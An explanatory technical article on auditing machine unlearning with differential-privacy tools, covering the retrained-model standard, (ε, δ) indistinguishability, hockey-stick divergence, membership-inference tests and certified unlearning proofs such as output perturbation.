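# Auditing machine unlearning with differential-privacy methods: what hockey-stick divergence tests can and cannot certify about removed training data

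## What does it mean to say that a model has forgotten its training data?

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model, ideally with much less computation than retraining the model without them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who envisioned systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Researchers use "forgetting" as a metaphor, and count a model as having forgotten an example when it stands in a certain relation to the models that training without that example would have produced.

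Training a neural network spreads each example's contribution across the parameters, so an operator can't find and delete it like a record in a database. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them on small batches of examples in turn, reducing the error on each batch. Each adjustment builds on all the earlier ones, so after many thousands of steps the contribution of any one example is mixed with the rest. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data-protection regulator, describes this contribution as diffuse and the methods for tracing it as unfinished research. Deleting the file from the server after training doesn't change the parameters, and models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. But a model may also never memorise a given record, because its capacity is limited or because of the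 random order of training. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure rights in machine learning, concludes that any assessment of what a model has stored must start from the model and not from the list of its training data.

Many of the reasons for removing that influence are legal. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people in certain cases to have their personal data erased. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data-protection regulators, says that full erasure from an AI system means deleting both the data used for training and the influence of that data. CNIL applies the right to any model that is not anonymous, though it lets a company refuse when retraining would be disproportionate. Copyright is a newer reason. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised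 in OpenAI's models were reproductions, and ordered the company to stop reproducing nine songs both in its outputs and in the model, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de. Developers also have reason to remove the influence of training data that turn out to be mislabelled, outdated or planted by an attacker.

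### The retrained model as the yardstick

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scenario used in a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A company has trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask for their data to be deleted. Their photographs form the *forget set*, and the other photographs form the *retain set*. The model that the company trained on all the photographs is the *original model*. Training again from scratch on the retain set alone would produce a *retrained model*. An unlearning algorithm instead adjusts the original model's parameters to produce an *unlearned model*. Retraining already solves the problem, so an unlearning algorithm is only worth having if it needs much less computation. The organisers capped the running time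 of entries at roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes.

Taking the retrained model as the yardstick has a consequence that newcomers often find odd. Forgetting a photograph does not mean getting it wrong. A retrained age predictor will estimate many of the deleted users' ages quite well, because it learned about faces in general from everyone else. The only thing to remove is the extra accuracy that came from having trained on those particular pictures. A quantity from earlier work by Feldman, which Triantafillou and colleagues use to make this precise, is the memorisation score of an example:

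score = Pr(correct answer, when training includes the example) − Pr(correct answer, when training leaves it out)

Their example is a picture of a cat labelled "chair". Models trained on the picture can learn to answer "chair", while models that were not trained on it rarely do, so the score is high. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the score is close to zero because a model can recognise it after training on other cats. Successfully unlearning the mislabelled picture brings back the answer "cat", while unlearning the ordinary one changes almost nothing. An algorithm that made the model fail on the ordinary picture would have gone too far and left a new sign that something had happened to that picture.

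Researchers also use the word "unlearning" for the removal of whole concepts or abilities, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. This includes removing the influence of relevant examples that nobody has listed. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for this task and call the removal of listed examples "untraining". *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), a position paper, similarly objects to using the word for any change in a model's outputs. A filter that blocks a person's name may serve that person well, and CNIL accepts robust filters as a fallback where retraining is disproportionate, but a filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The formal standard is defined by a precisely specified forget set and the model that retraining without it would have produced.

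### Why the comparison is between two distributions

Retraining on the same retain set, however, can produce different models. Training uses random numbers, determined by a starting value called the seed, to set the initial parameters and the order of the batches. Two models retrained with different seeds will have slightly different parameters, so a difference between an unlearned model and one retrained model does not prove that unlearning failed.

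Training a model without certain photographs gives a probability distribution over models, that is, how likely each possible set of parameters is to come out. Training an original model with a random seed and then running the unlearning algorithm on it gives a second distribution. "As if never trained on these photographs" means that the two distributions are the same, or nearly so. Somebody who received a single model could then guess which procedure had produced it with little better than chance accuracy. Forgetting in this sense is a property of the procedure rather than of a single model, since the same set of parameters might come out of either procedure.

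### Differential privacy and the (ε, δ) inequality

The usual measure of "nearly" comes from differential privacy, a definition devised for publishing statistics about confidential data. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise to each person that taking part in a study will not affect them. A study may find that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they rise whether or not that smoker took part. Differential privacy limits the effect of each person's participation while preserving the general finding, much as a retrained age predictor can still estimate ages from faces.

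Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one person's record. A randomised analysis is differentially private if it gives every result with similar probability on any two neighbouring datasets. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post by a privacy researcher named Ted, illustrates this with a survey on drug use. Each participant secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then answers "yes" 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. Since a user is three times as likely to answer "yes", that answer is some evidence of drug use but far from proof. With enough participants, the researcher can still estimate the overall rate of drug use.

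The general form replaces the factor of three with e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is zero or more, and adds a small allowance δ (delta). Write A(D) for the random output of procedure A on dataset D. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr(A(D₁) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D₂) ∈ E) + δ.

The probability of any event with one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability with the neighbouring dataset, plus δ. For the survey, e^ε = 3, so ε is about 1.1, and δ is zero.

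When δ is zero, e^ε is also the largest factor by which one output can change an observer's odds on which of the two datasets was used. This factor grows exponentially with ε, so values of ε that look close together can allow very different shifts in the odds.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
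| 1 | about 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.1, an observer learns almost nothing. The inequality still holds at ε = 10, but it allows the observer to become nearly certain about someone they hardly suspected before.

The allowance δ covers rare outputs that break the e^ε limit. People often describe it as the probability that something goes wrong. *The privacy loss random variable* calls this a bit of a shortcut, because δ also depends on how far each output exceeds the limit. Its example adds bell-curve noise to a headcount and sets e^ε at 3. The outputs over the limit have a total probability of about 0.054, but a δ of about 0.011 is enough because most of them exceed the limit only slightly. The hockey-stick divergence is the smallest δ that makes the inequality true in one direction at a given ε.

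For unlearning, the two neighbouring datasets give way to two procedures. With U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained model, both random, the requirement is that for every set E of possible models

Pr(U ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ E) + δ and Pr(R ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U ∈ E) + δ.

Two distributions that satisfy both lines are *(ε, δ)-indistinguishable*, a term *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also uses. Published definitions vary in details such as whether the limit must hold for every dataset or only for the one at hand. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that this kind of closeness to retraining is still the typical formal standard.

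Here too, a small ε means little unless δ is also very small. A company that retrains properly for 99% of deletion requests, but ignores a random 1% and returns the original model, satisfies both lines with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

Differential privacy and unlearning use the same inequality for different aims. Differential privacy limits the influence of every person's record before anyone asks for removal. Unlearning removes the influence of chosen records afterwards and sets no limit on the rest, so the unlearned model may have memorised the retain set completely. If the original training was itself (ε, δ)-differentially private, the original model already meets the unlearning standard for the removal of any single record, and the company need not change it. However, the noise added in private training generally reduces accuracy, whether or not a removal request ever arrives.

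### Exact, certified and heuristic unlearning

*Exact unlearning* is the case ε = δ = 0, in which the two distributions are identical. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the only known way to achieve this for neural networks is to retrain at least part of the model from scratch. The best-known way to reduce the retraining is SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), which *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, treats as a separate family. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines their answers. To delete examples, the developer retrains only the sub-models whose shards contained them. SISA does not reduce retraining if the forget set is spread over every shard. The combined model may also perform worse than a single large one.

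*Certified unlearning* allows a small difference from retraining, with a mathematical proof that the difference stays within a stated ε and δ. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is a recent example that uses the retrained model as its "gold standard". *Heuristic unlearning* has no such proof. Developers adjust the original model in some plausible way, for example by training it further on the retain set, and judge the result by experiment. The true ε of a heuristic method might be tiny or enormous, and it can't be determined from the method's design. Much of the literature calls both kinds "approximate unlearning", which hides whether a method has a proof, the difference that matters most to someone relying on the result. Companies that use approximate methods must verify the outcome, and Graßhoff and colleagues found no standard mechanism for doing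 so.

### Tests, attacks and the meaning of "certify"

Most experiments that evaluate unlearning are hypothesis tests. A hypothesis test is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether an observation fits a starting assumption (the *null hypothesis*) badly enough to reject the assumption.

Suppose an auditor receives an age predictor and wants to find out whether it carries traces of one woman's photograph. The null hypothesis is that the model was retrained without her picture. The auditor retrains many such models and finds that 5% of them give her true age group a probability above 90%. The auditor then decides to reject the null hypothesis if the model under examination also gives that group a probability above 90%. This rule wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time, which is its *type I error*. If 60% of unlearned models exceed the same threshold, the rule catches an unlearned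 model with probability 60%, which is its *power*, and misses it with probability 40%.

The same rule is a simple *membership inference attack*, a method for guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. If a positive guess means "her photograph was in the training data", the attacker has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 40%. The competition's organisers used unlearning as their null hypothesis instead, which only swaps the labels. The attack depends on the comparison with retrained models. Confidence above 90% is no evidence by itself, since any good age predictor might be that confident about a face with typical features.

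If someone claimed ε = 1 and δ = 0, unlearned models could go above 90% at most 2.7 times as often as retrained ones, or in about 14% of cases. A true rate of 60% refutes the claim, because it is 12 times the retrained rate, which requires an ε of at least 2.5. More generally, as *Differential Privacy as Hypothesis Testing* explains for differential privacy, an attacker cannot keep both error rates low when ε is small. With δ at zero, no attack can push both below 47.5% at ε = 0.1, or below about 27% at ε = 1, however much computing power the attacker has. At ε = 10 the limit is about 0.005%, which is hardly any protection.

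A failed attack is much harder to interpret. An attacker who looked only at the size of the model's file would do no better than chance against any model, even the original model before any unlearning. The competition's organisers therefore tried many decision rules on each photograph and kept the one that best separated unlearned from retrained models. Even the best rule an auditor finds gives only a lower bound on ε, because a better rule may exist. Certifying forgetting means guaranteeing an upper bound on the remaining influence, stated as an ε and a δ, that holds for every possible event, including those no auditor has thought to examine.

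## What does the hockey-stick divergence measure?

The hockey-stick divergence measures how far one probability distribution exceeds a fixed multiple of another. In the age predictor example, 60% of unlearned models gave the woman's true age group a probability above 90%, but ε = 1 allows for only about 14%. That leaves 46 percentage points for δ to cover, so a claim of ε = 1 is false for any δ below 0.46. An auditor could also examine events other than "above 90%", and the divergence is the largest excess across all events.

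### Definition and witness function

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outcomes, with p(x) and q(x) the probabilities (or, for continuous outcomes, the densities) that they give to an outcome x. The ratio p(x)/q(x), written dP/dQ, is how many times more probable x is under P than under Q. For any number γ of at least 1,

HS_γ(P||Q) = the expectation under Q of max(dP/dQ − γ, 0).

The function max(t − γ, 0) is zero until t reaches γ and then rises in a straight line, so its graph looks like a hockey stick. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, trace the name to this shape. Sharma and Warsi (2012), in *On the strong converses for the quantum channel capacity theorems*, used the name for a quantum version of the divergence and noted that the function was already familiar in finance. A call option, for example, pays nothing until the share price passes an agreed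 level, and then pays one euro for every euro above it. *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages* (2021) credits Barthe and Olmedo with connecting the divergence to differential privacy in 2013.

Taking the expectation under Q means multiplying each term by q(x) and adding up, which gives

HS_γ(P||Q) = the sum over all x of max(p(x) − γq(x), 0).

If Q never produces an outcome x, the ratio is not finite, but the sum is still defined. Because q(x) is zero, x contributes its whole probability under P.

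Now take any event S. The difference P(S) − γQ(S) is the sum of p(x) − γq(x) over the outcomes in S, and some of these terms may be negative. Removing the outcomes with negative terms from S makes the total larger, and so does adding any outcome with a positive term that S had left out. The best possible S therefore consists of exactly the outcomes where p(x) exceeds γq(x), and its total is the sum in the last formula. Hence

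HS_γ(P||Q) = the largest value of P(S) − γQ(S) over all events S.

The *witness function* equals 1 on the outcomes in this best event and 0 everywhere else. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, write the same quantity as the largest value of E_P[g] − γE_Q[g], where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q and the function g may take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.3 at some outcome, the auditor accuses the model with probability 0.3 after seeing that outcome. Allowing values between 0 and 1 never raises the maximum, because it is reached when g is 1 wherever p − γq is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. In practice an auditor does not know p and q and has to estimate the witness function from samples.

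With U and R as before, the (ε, δ) inequality Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) + δ holds for every S exactly when the largest value of Pr(U ∈ S) − e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) is at most δ. That largest value is HS(U||R) at γ = e^ε. *Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients* (2020) states this equivalence as a theorem for differential privacy. For unlearning, U and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if and only if HS(U||R) and HS(R||U) are both at most δ at γ = e^ε.

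The inequality has to cover sets of outcomes as well as single ones. Suppose a model reveals a secret in 1% of runs and appends a random six-digit number each time. Each exact output containing the secret then has a probability of one in a hundred million, so a check of single outputs with a δ of one in a million would miss the leak. The set of all outputs containing the secret has a probability of 1%, which is well above δ.

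### Two bell curves

Suppose an auditor computes one number from each model, such as a rescaled error on the woman's photograph. Among retrained models this number follows the bell curve N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among unlearned models it follows N(1,1), the same curve moved one unit to the right. Dividing the two densities gives

dP/dQ = e^(x − 1/2),

which exceeds e^ε when x is greater than ε + 1/2. The witness is therefore a simple threshold that moves to the right as ε grows. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a number drawn from N(0,1) is at most t. An unlearned model passes the threshold with probability Φ(1/2 − ε) and a retrained one with probability Φ(−1/2 − ε), so that

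HS = Φ(1/2 − ε) − e^ε · Φ(−1/2 − ε).

The two curves are mirror images of each other, so the value is the same in both directions.

| ε | Threshold | Unlearned models beyond it | Retrained models beyond it | HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.383 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 6.7% | 0.127 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.7% | 0.62% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.62% | 0.023% | 0.0015 |

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved the general formula for results with bell-curve noise. At a given ε, the divergence depends on the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) calls this ratio μ, and here it equals 1. Doubling the standard deviation halves μ and reduces the divergence at ε = 1 from 0.127 to about 0.007.

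As with the noisy headcount, δ can be smaller than the probability of breaking the limit. At ε = 1, δ is 0.127 and the probability is 0.31. The classical method for choosing the noise keeps this probability below the target δ, so it adds more noise than the definition requires. Balle and Wang's exact formula reduced the noise variance by at least a third in their experiments.

The divergence between the bell curves never reaches zero, because for any ε, the ratio exceeds e^ε at every number above ε + 1/2. No finite ε therefore holds with δ = 0, as Mironov (2017) notes in *Rényi Differential Privacy* for bell-curve noise in general. By contrast, the drug-use survey with coin flips has "yes" rates of 75% and 25%, so its HS is 0.75 − 0.25γ, which reaches zero at γ = 3 and stays there.

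### A secret that leaks once in a hundred runs

Another unlearned model might behave exactly like the retrained one in 99% of runs and, in the other 1%, emit a secret from the forget set that the retrained model never emits. Every ordinary output is 0.99 times as probable under U as under R, so it adds nothing to HS(U||R) for any γ of at least 1. The secret adds its full 0.01 for every γ, because its probability under R is zero. HS(U||R) therefore stays at 0.01 however large ε is.

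In the other direction, the divergence HS(R||U) comes from the set of all ordinary outputs, which has probability 1 under R and 0.99 under U. It equals 1 − 0.99γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 1 and reaches zero at an ε of only about 0.01. An auditor who computed this direction alone would find almost perfect forgetting. *DP-Auditorium* (Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023), a software library for testing privacy claims, therefore computes the divergence in both directions and uses the larger value.

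At ε = 2.32, the divergence between the bell curves is about 0.01, the same as for the leak, so the pair (2.32, 0.01) describes both. At ε = 5, the divergence between the bell curves is below one in a million, while the leak still gives 0.01. Mironov objects to quoting a single (ε, δ) pair for this reason, since it cannot distinguish a protection that weakens gradually from one that occasionally fails completely. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of an observer's beliefs. With bell-curve noise, the observer may become very confident but never certain, whereas a leaked record makes the observer certain, whatever they believed before.

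Researchers disagree about how much the second kind of failure matters in practice. An algorithm that publishes a random fraction δ of a database satisfies the definition even at ε = 0, much like the company that ignores 1% of deletion requests. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, therefore recommends keeping δ far below one divided by the number of records, but adds that the algorithms people use do not fail this way. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same point about most of them. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* argues, however, that any procedure that sometimes releases a value unchanged can fail completely, and gives the example of a method for publishing quantiles that picks its answer from the values in the dataset.

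The reassurance depends on knowing how the noise was added. It applies to an unlearning algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to the parameters, but not to a heuristic algorithm, which may leave a memorised phone number intact and output it on rare occasions.

### Claims with δ = 0 and claims with δ above 0

A *pure* claim states an ε with δ = 0, which means the hockey-stick divergence at e^ε is zero in both directions. An *approximate* claim allows a δ above zero, which means the divergence is at most δ in both directions. A test can therefore refute the pure claim without refuting the approximate one.

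For the bell curves at ε = 3, HS is 0.0015, so the pure claim is false but the approximate claim with δ = 0.01 is true. A sensitive enough test would correctly reject the hypothesis that HS = 0, but this would not be evidence against the approximate claim. To refute the approximate claim, an auditor has to show that the divergence exceeds 0.01.

Ribero and colleagues use "HS = 0 in both directions" as the null hypothesis of their unlearning test, so a rejection refutes a pure claim, meaning one with δ = 0. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* also analyzes only δ = 0 and leaves larger values to future work. This matters for certificates that rely on bell-curve noise, because their δ is always above zero. An auditor of the two bell curves who looked only beyond 3.5 would find 0.62% of unlearned models and 0.023% of retrained models there, a ratio of about 27, and conclude that the pure ε is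 at least 3.3. Moving the threshold further out would raise that figure without limit, but a certificate of ε = 3 with δ = 0.01 would remain correct. The event "beyond 3.5" cannot refute that certificate, because its total probability among unlearned models, 0.62%, is less than δ.

### The attacker's two error rates

The two directions of the divergence also limit how well anyone can tell unlearned from retrained models. Let an attacker answer "unlearned" whenever the model falls in some event S. The false positive rate (FPR) is then Pr(R ∈ S), and the false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − Pr(U ∈ S). The derivation in *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) substitutes these rates into the definition. The first inequality becomes 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, or

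FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Applying the second inequality to the outcomes outside S gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ, or

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, showed that the converse is also true. If both lines hold for every S, the (ε, δ) guarantee holds, so describing the guarantee in terms of attackers is equivalent to describing it in terms of events.

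Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, and an attacker tolerates a false positive rate of 1%. By the first line, the false negative rate is then at least 96.3%, so the attacker recognises at most 3.7% of unlearned models. An attacker who tolerates no false positives can recognise at most a fraction δ of them, here 1%. The leaking model reaches this limit, because an attacker who answers "unlearned" only on seeing the secret is never wrong about a retrained model and catches 1% of unlearned ones.

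Each (ε, δ) pair corresponds to a boundary made of straight segments on a plot of false positive rate against false negative rate. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the formula. The best attacks on Gaussian noise trace a smooth curve that no single boundary of this kind can match. The blog *Ted is writing things* plots an example that satisfies ε = 2 with δ = 0.00001. That pair alone would allow an attacker to reduce both error rates to about 12%, but on the actual curve an attacker can only reduce both to about 40%.

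*$E_{\gamma}$-Resolvability* (Liu, Cuff and Verdú, 2015) relates γ to the attacker's odds before seeing any evidence. If retrained models are γ times as common as unlearned ones, always answering "retrained" is correct with probability γ/(1 + γ), and the best attacker improves on this by HS_γ(U||R)/(1 + γ). For the bell curves at even odds, accuracy rises from 50% to 69%. When retrained models are e^3, or about 20, times as common, the improvement is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A large γ therefore describes an attacker who needs strong evidence before answering "unlearned".

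### Looking only at outputs

Auditors rarely compare parameters directly. They show the model a photograph and record its answer, or compute an error, and work with the result. Such a step is *post-processing*: a function f, possibly random, that turns each model into something simpler. The post-processing rule is that

HS_γ(f(P)||f(Q)) ≤ HS_γ(P||Q).

To prove this when f is not random, let T be any event among the outputs, such as "confidence above 90%". The models whose outputs fall in T form an event S, which has the same probabilities under P and Q as T. Any difference P − γQ that an auditor can find among outputs therefore also exists among models. Since there may be other events among models too, the largest difference there is at least as large as the largest among outputs. If f is random, let g(x) be the probability that model x gives an output in T. Since g lies between 0 and 1,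 E_P[g] − γE_Q[g] is at most the maximum over all such functions, which is the divergence between P and Q.

The function may use anything the auditor knows, including the deleted photograph, as long as it treats both kinds of model alike. A divergence above δ between the outputs therefore refutes the claim about the models. A small divergence is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the function may have removed information that distinguishes the models. For example, suppose an auditor of the bell curves at ε = 1 recorded only whether each number was above 0.5. This would be true 69% of the time for one curve and 31% for the other. Since 69% is less than e times 31%, the auditor would calculate a divergence of zero, although the true value is 0.127.

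Liu and colleagues point out that the probability of breaking the e^ε limit does not obey this rule. Suppose P gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and Q gives them 0.01, 0.22 and 0.77. With γ = 2, only the first outcome breaks the limit, so the probability of breaking it under P is 0.1. If the first two outcomes are merged, the new outcome has probability 0.5 under P and 0.23 under Q, a ratio of about 2.2. The probability of breaking the limit then rises to 0.5, while the hockey-stick divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.04. A privacy measure that could get worse when someone discards information would be awkward to audit, which is a good reason to define δ through the divergence.

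### Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

At γ = 1, which corresponds to ε = 0, the hockey-stick divergence is the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. Liu and colleagues prove that HS never increases with γ and lies between 1 − γ(1 − TV) and TV. For the leaking model, HS(U||R) equals the upper bound, and HS(R||U) equals the lower bound until that bound reaches zero. Total variation alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a difference will disappear at a slightly larger ε or persist at every ε.

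The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average under P of the logarithm of dP/dQ. It is 0.5 for the bell curves. For the leaking model, it is infinite from U to R, because one output has an infinite ratio, and about 0.01 from R to U. *Pinsker's inequality* shows that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence implies a small total variation, but Sason and Verdú point out that the converse fails in general. The leaking model is an example, because its total variation is only 0.01 even though its divergence from U to R is infinite.

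*Failure of the Asymptotic Equipartition Property for Quantum Channels* (2026) expresses the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q as the integral of HS_γ(P||Q)/γ + HS_γ(Q||P)/γ² over all γ from 1 upwards. Combining every γ into a single number can obscure a rare, severe leak. If the retrained model also emitted the secret, but only once in a million runs, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from U to R would be about 0.08, a sixth of the value for the bell curves, so the leaking model would look far better by that measure. At ε = 5, its hockey-stick divergence would still be about 0.0099, some 17,000 times that of the bell curves.

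## What do certified unlearning algorithms promise, and how is the promise proved?

A certified unlearning algorithm comes with a proof that, at γ = e^ε, the hockey-stick divergence between its unlearned models and some reference models is at most δ in both directions. Published definitions differ in which reference models they use and how many datasets the proof has to cover. Most proofs bound how far deleting the forget set can move the parameters, and the algorithm adds enough random noise to hide a move of that size.

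### Which models must be indistinguishable

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) compares the unlearned model with a model retrained by the same algorithm. The (ε, δ) inequality must hold for every dataset, every deleted example and every event. Two models can have nearly the same parameters and still fail this test. Suppose a linear model has one weight per training example, and each weight stays at zero unless its example was in the data. Shrinking a weight from 5 to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees a nonzero weight knows that the example was there. Noise can hide this difference only if the retrained model contains noise too. Under this definition, a company therefore generally has to train with noise from the start, even if nobody asks for a deletion.

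*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) compares the unlearned model with a different reference, which is made by training a model on the retain set alone and running the same unlearning algorithm on it with an empty forget set. The company can then use a noise-free original model until the first request arrives. An auditor of such an algorithm has to run it on the retrained models as well. Otherwise the auditor would be comparing noisy models with noise-free ones, and could easily tell them apart without refuting the designers' claim.

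*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the unlearned model be close to the output of some reference algorithm that never sees the forget set. The definition becomes that of Guo and colleagues if the reference is the training algorithm, and that of Sekhari and colleagues, which the paper mainly uses, if the reference is the unlearning algorithm with an empty forget set. An auditor who does not know the reference can still compare unlearned models with each other. Suppose two models were trained on the same retain set, one with forget set A added and the other with forget set B, and each then unlearned its forget set. Both must be close to the same reference, so with δ = 0 they must be within 2ε of each other. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* relies on this argument.

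The definition by Triantafillou and colleagues covers only one dataset and one forget set, so they call it a weaker notion. It suits experiments, because an auditor can train many models on one dataset but not on all possible datasets. A single bad case refutes a claim about every dataset, but a good result on one forget set is little evidence about the next. For example, when Guo and colleagues removed handwritten digits from a classifier, oddly shaped 3s and 8s had far more influence on the parameters than typical ones, which makes them harder to remove.

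*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) requires its guarantee to hold for all datasets except a group with total probability of at most φ. A single dataset where the guarantee fails does not refute this claim, because it may belong to that group.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* also makes the definition stricter by requiring the guarantee to hold for an observer who knows the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Only the noise that the algorithm adds can then hide a deleted example, because differences between seeds no longer help.

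### Private training and the cost of many deletions

Differentially private training covers the deletion of any one record with no further step. But an algorithm can support unlearning without being differentially private. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by looking up the most similar training example. It stores its training data, so it is not private at all, but an operator can unlearn an example perfectly by deleting it from the stored data.

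The guarantee weakens as deletions accumulate. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of some event when the training data lack none, one and two of the records. Privacy for single records gives p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ and p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ. Putting the second inequality into the first gives

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Repeating this for k deletions, known as *group privacy*, turns ε into kε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). A guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one record becomes one with ε = 10 and a δ of about 0.13 for ten records, which is hardly any protection.

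To guarantee ε = 1 for a hundred deletions, the developer has to train with ε = 0.01 per record. Koloskova and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of the noise in private training must grow at least in proportion to k, the number of deletions the guarantee covers. The developer also has to choose k before training, without knowing how many people will ask for deletion.

### Output perturbation on a convex loss

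*Output perturbation* adds noise to the finished parameters. Its proof is simplest for models such as regularised logistic regression, where the training error, or loss, is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point.

Let the model have d parameters and let the training set contain n examples, of which k are to be deleted. Training finds the parameters that minimise the average loss. The *gradient* of the loss is the vector of its slopes, and at the minimum it is zero. The proof makes two assumptions:

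- The gradient of the loss on any single example has a length of at most L, so no example can pull on the parameters without limit.
- The loss is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount c in every direction. At a distance r from its minimum, its gradient then has a length of at least c·r.

At the original model, the gradients of all n examples add up to zero. The gradients of the n − k retained examples therefore add up to the exact opposite of those of the k deleted ones, and this sum has a length of at most kL. The average gradient over the retained examples is then at most kL/(n − k). By strong convexity, the original model is within

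kL / (c(n − k))

of the retrained solution. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, use a bound twice as large. Call their bound Δ.

The algorithm now adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of the original model. The reference procedure adds the same kind of noise to the retrained solution, as in the definition by Sekhari and colleagues. The two distributions of models are clouds of the same shape whose centres are at most Δ apart. Along the line between the centres they are two bell curves, and in every other direction they are identical. If r is the distance between the centres divided by σ, the hockey-stick divergence is

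θ(r) = Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r),

which for r = 1 is the formula for the two bell curves in the previous section. The divergence grows with r, so it is enough to choose σ such that θ(Δ/σ) is at most δ. For ε below 1, a sufficient choice is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Suppose a company deletes 100 of 100,000 examples, with L = 1 and c = 0.1. Then Δ is about 0.02. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ must be 9.7 times Δ, or about 0.19. The noise vector typically has a length of about 1.9 in a model with 100 parameters and about 190 in a model with a million, although the distance it has to hide is still 0.02. Every parameter needs noise because the proof limits the length of the move but not its direction.

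### Moving closer before adding noise

The noise in output perturbation does not depend on which examples are in the forget set, so it has to be large enough to hide the deletion of any k examples. An algorithm that uses the forget set can first move the model towards the retrained solution and then add only enough noise to hide the remaining error. Guo and colleagues do this with a *Newton step*, which treats the loss on the retain set as exactly quadratic and moves the model to the minimum of that quadratic. For least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so the step reaches the retrained solution and needs no noise. For logistic regression some error remains, but it is small as long as the curvature of the loss does not change too abruptly.

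This error can still reveal the deleted example. The gradient on the retain set is zero at the retrained solution but not quite zero after a Newton step, and its direction depends on what was deleted. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss during the original training. An observer who doesn't know this term cannot tell a small leftover gradient from a slightly different random term. After each deletion, the algorithm adds a bound on the new error to a running total, and it retrains from scratch once the total exceeds a limit set by ε, δ and the scale of the random term.

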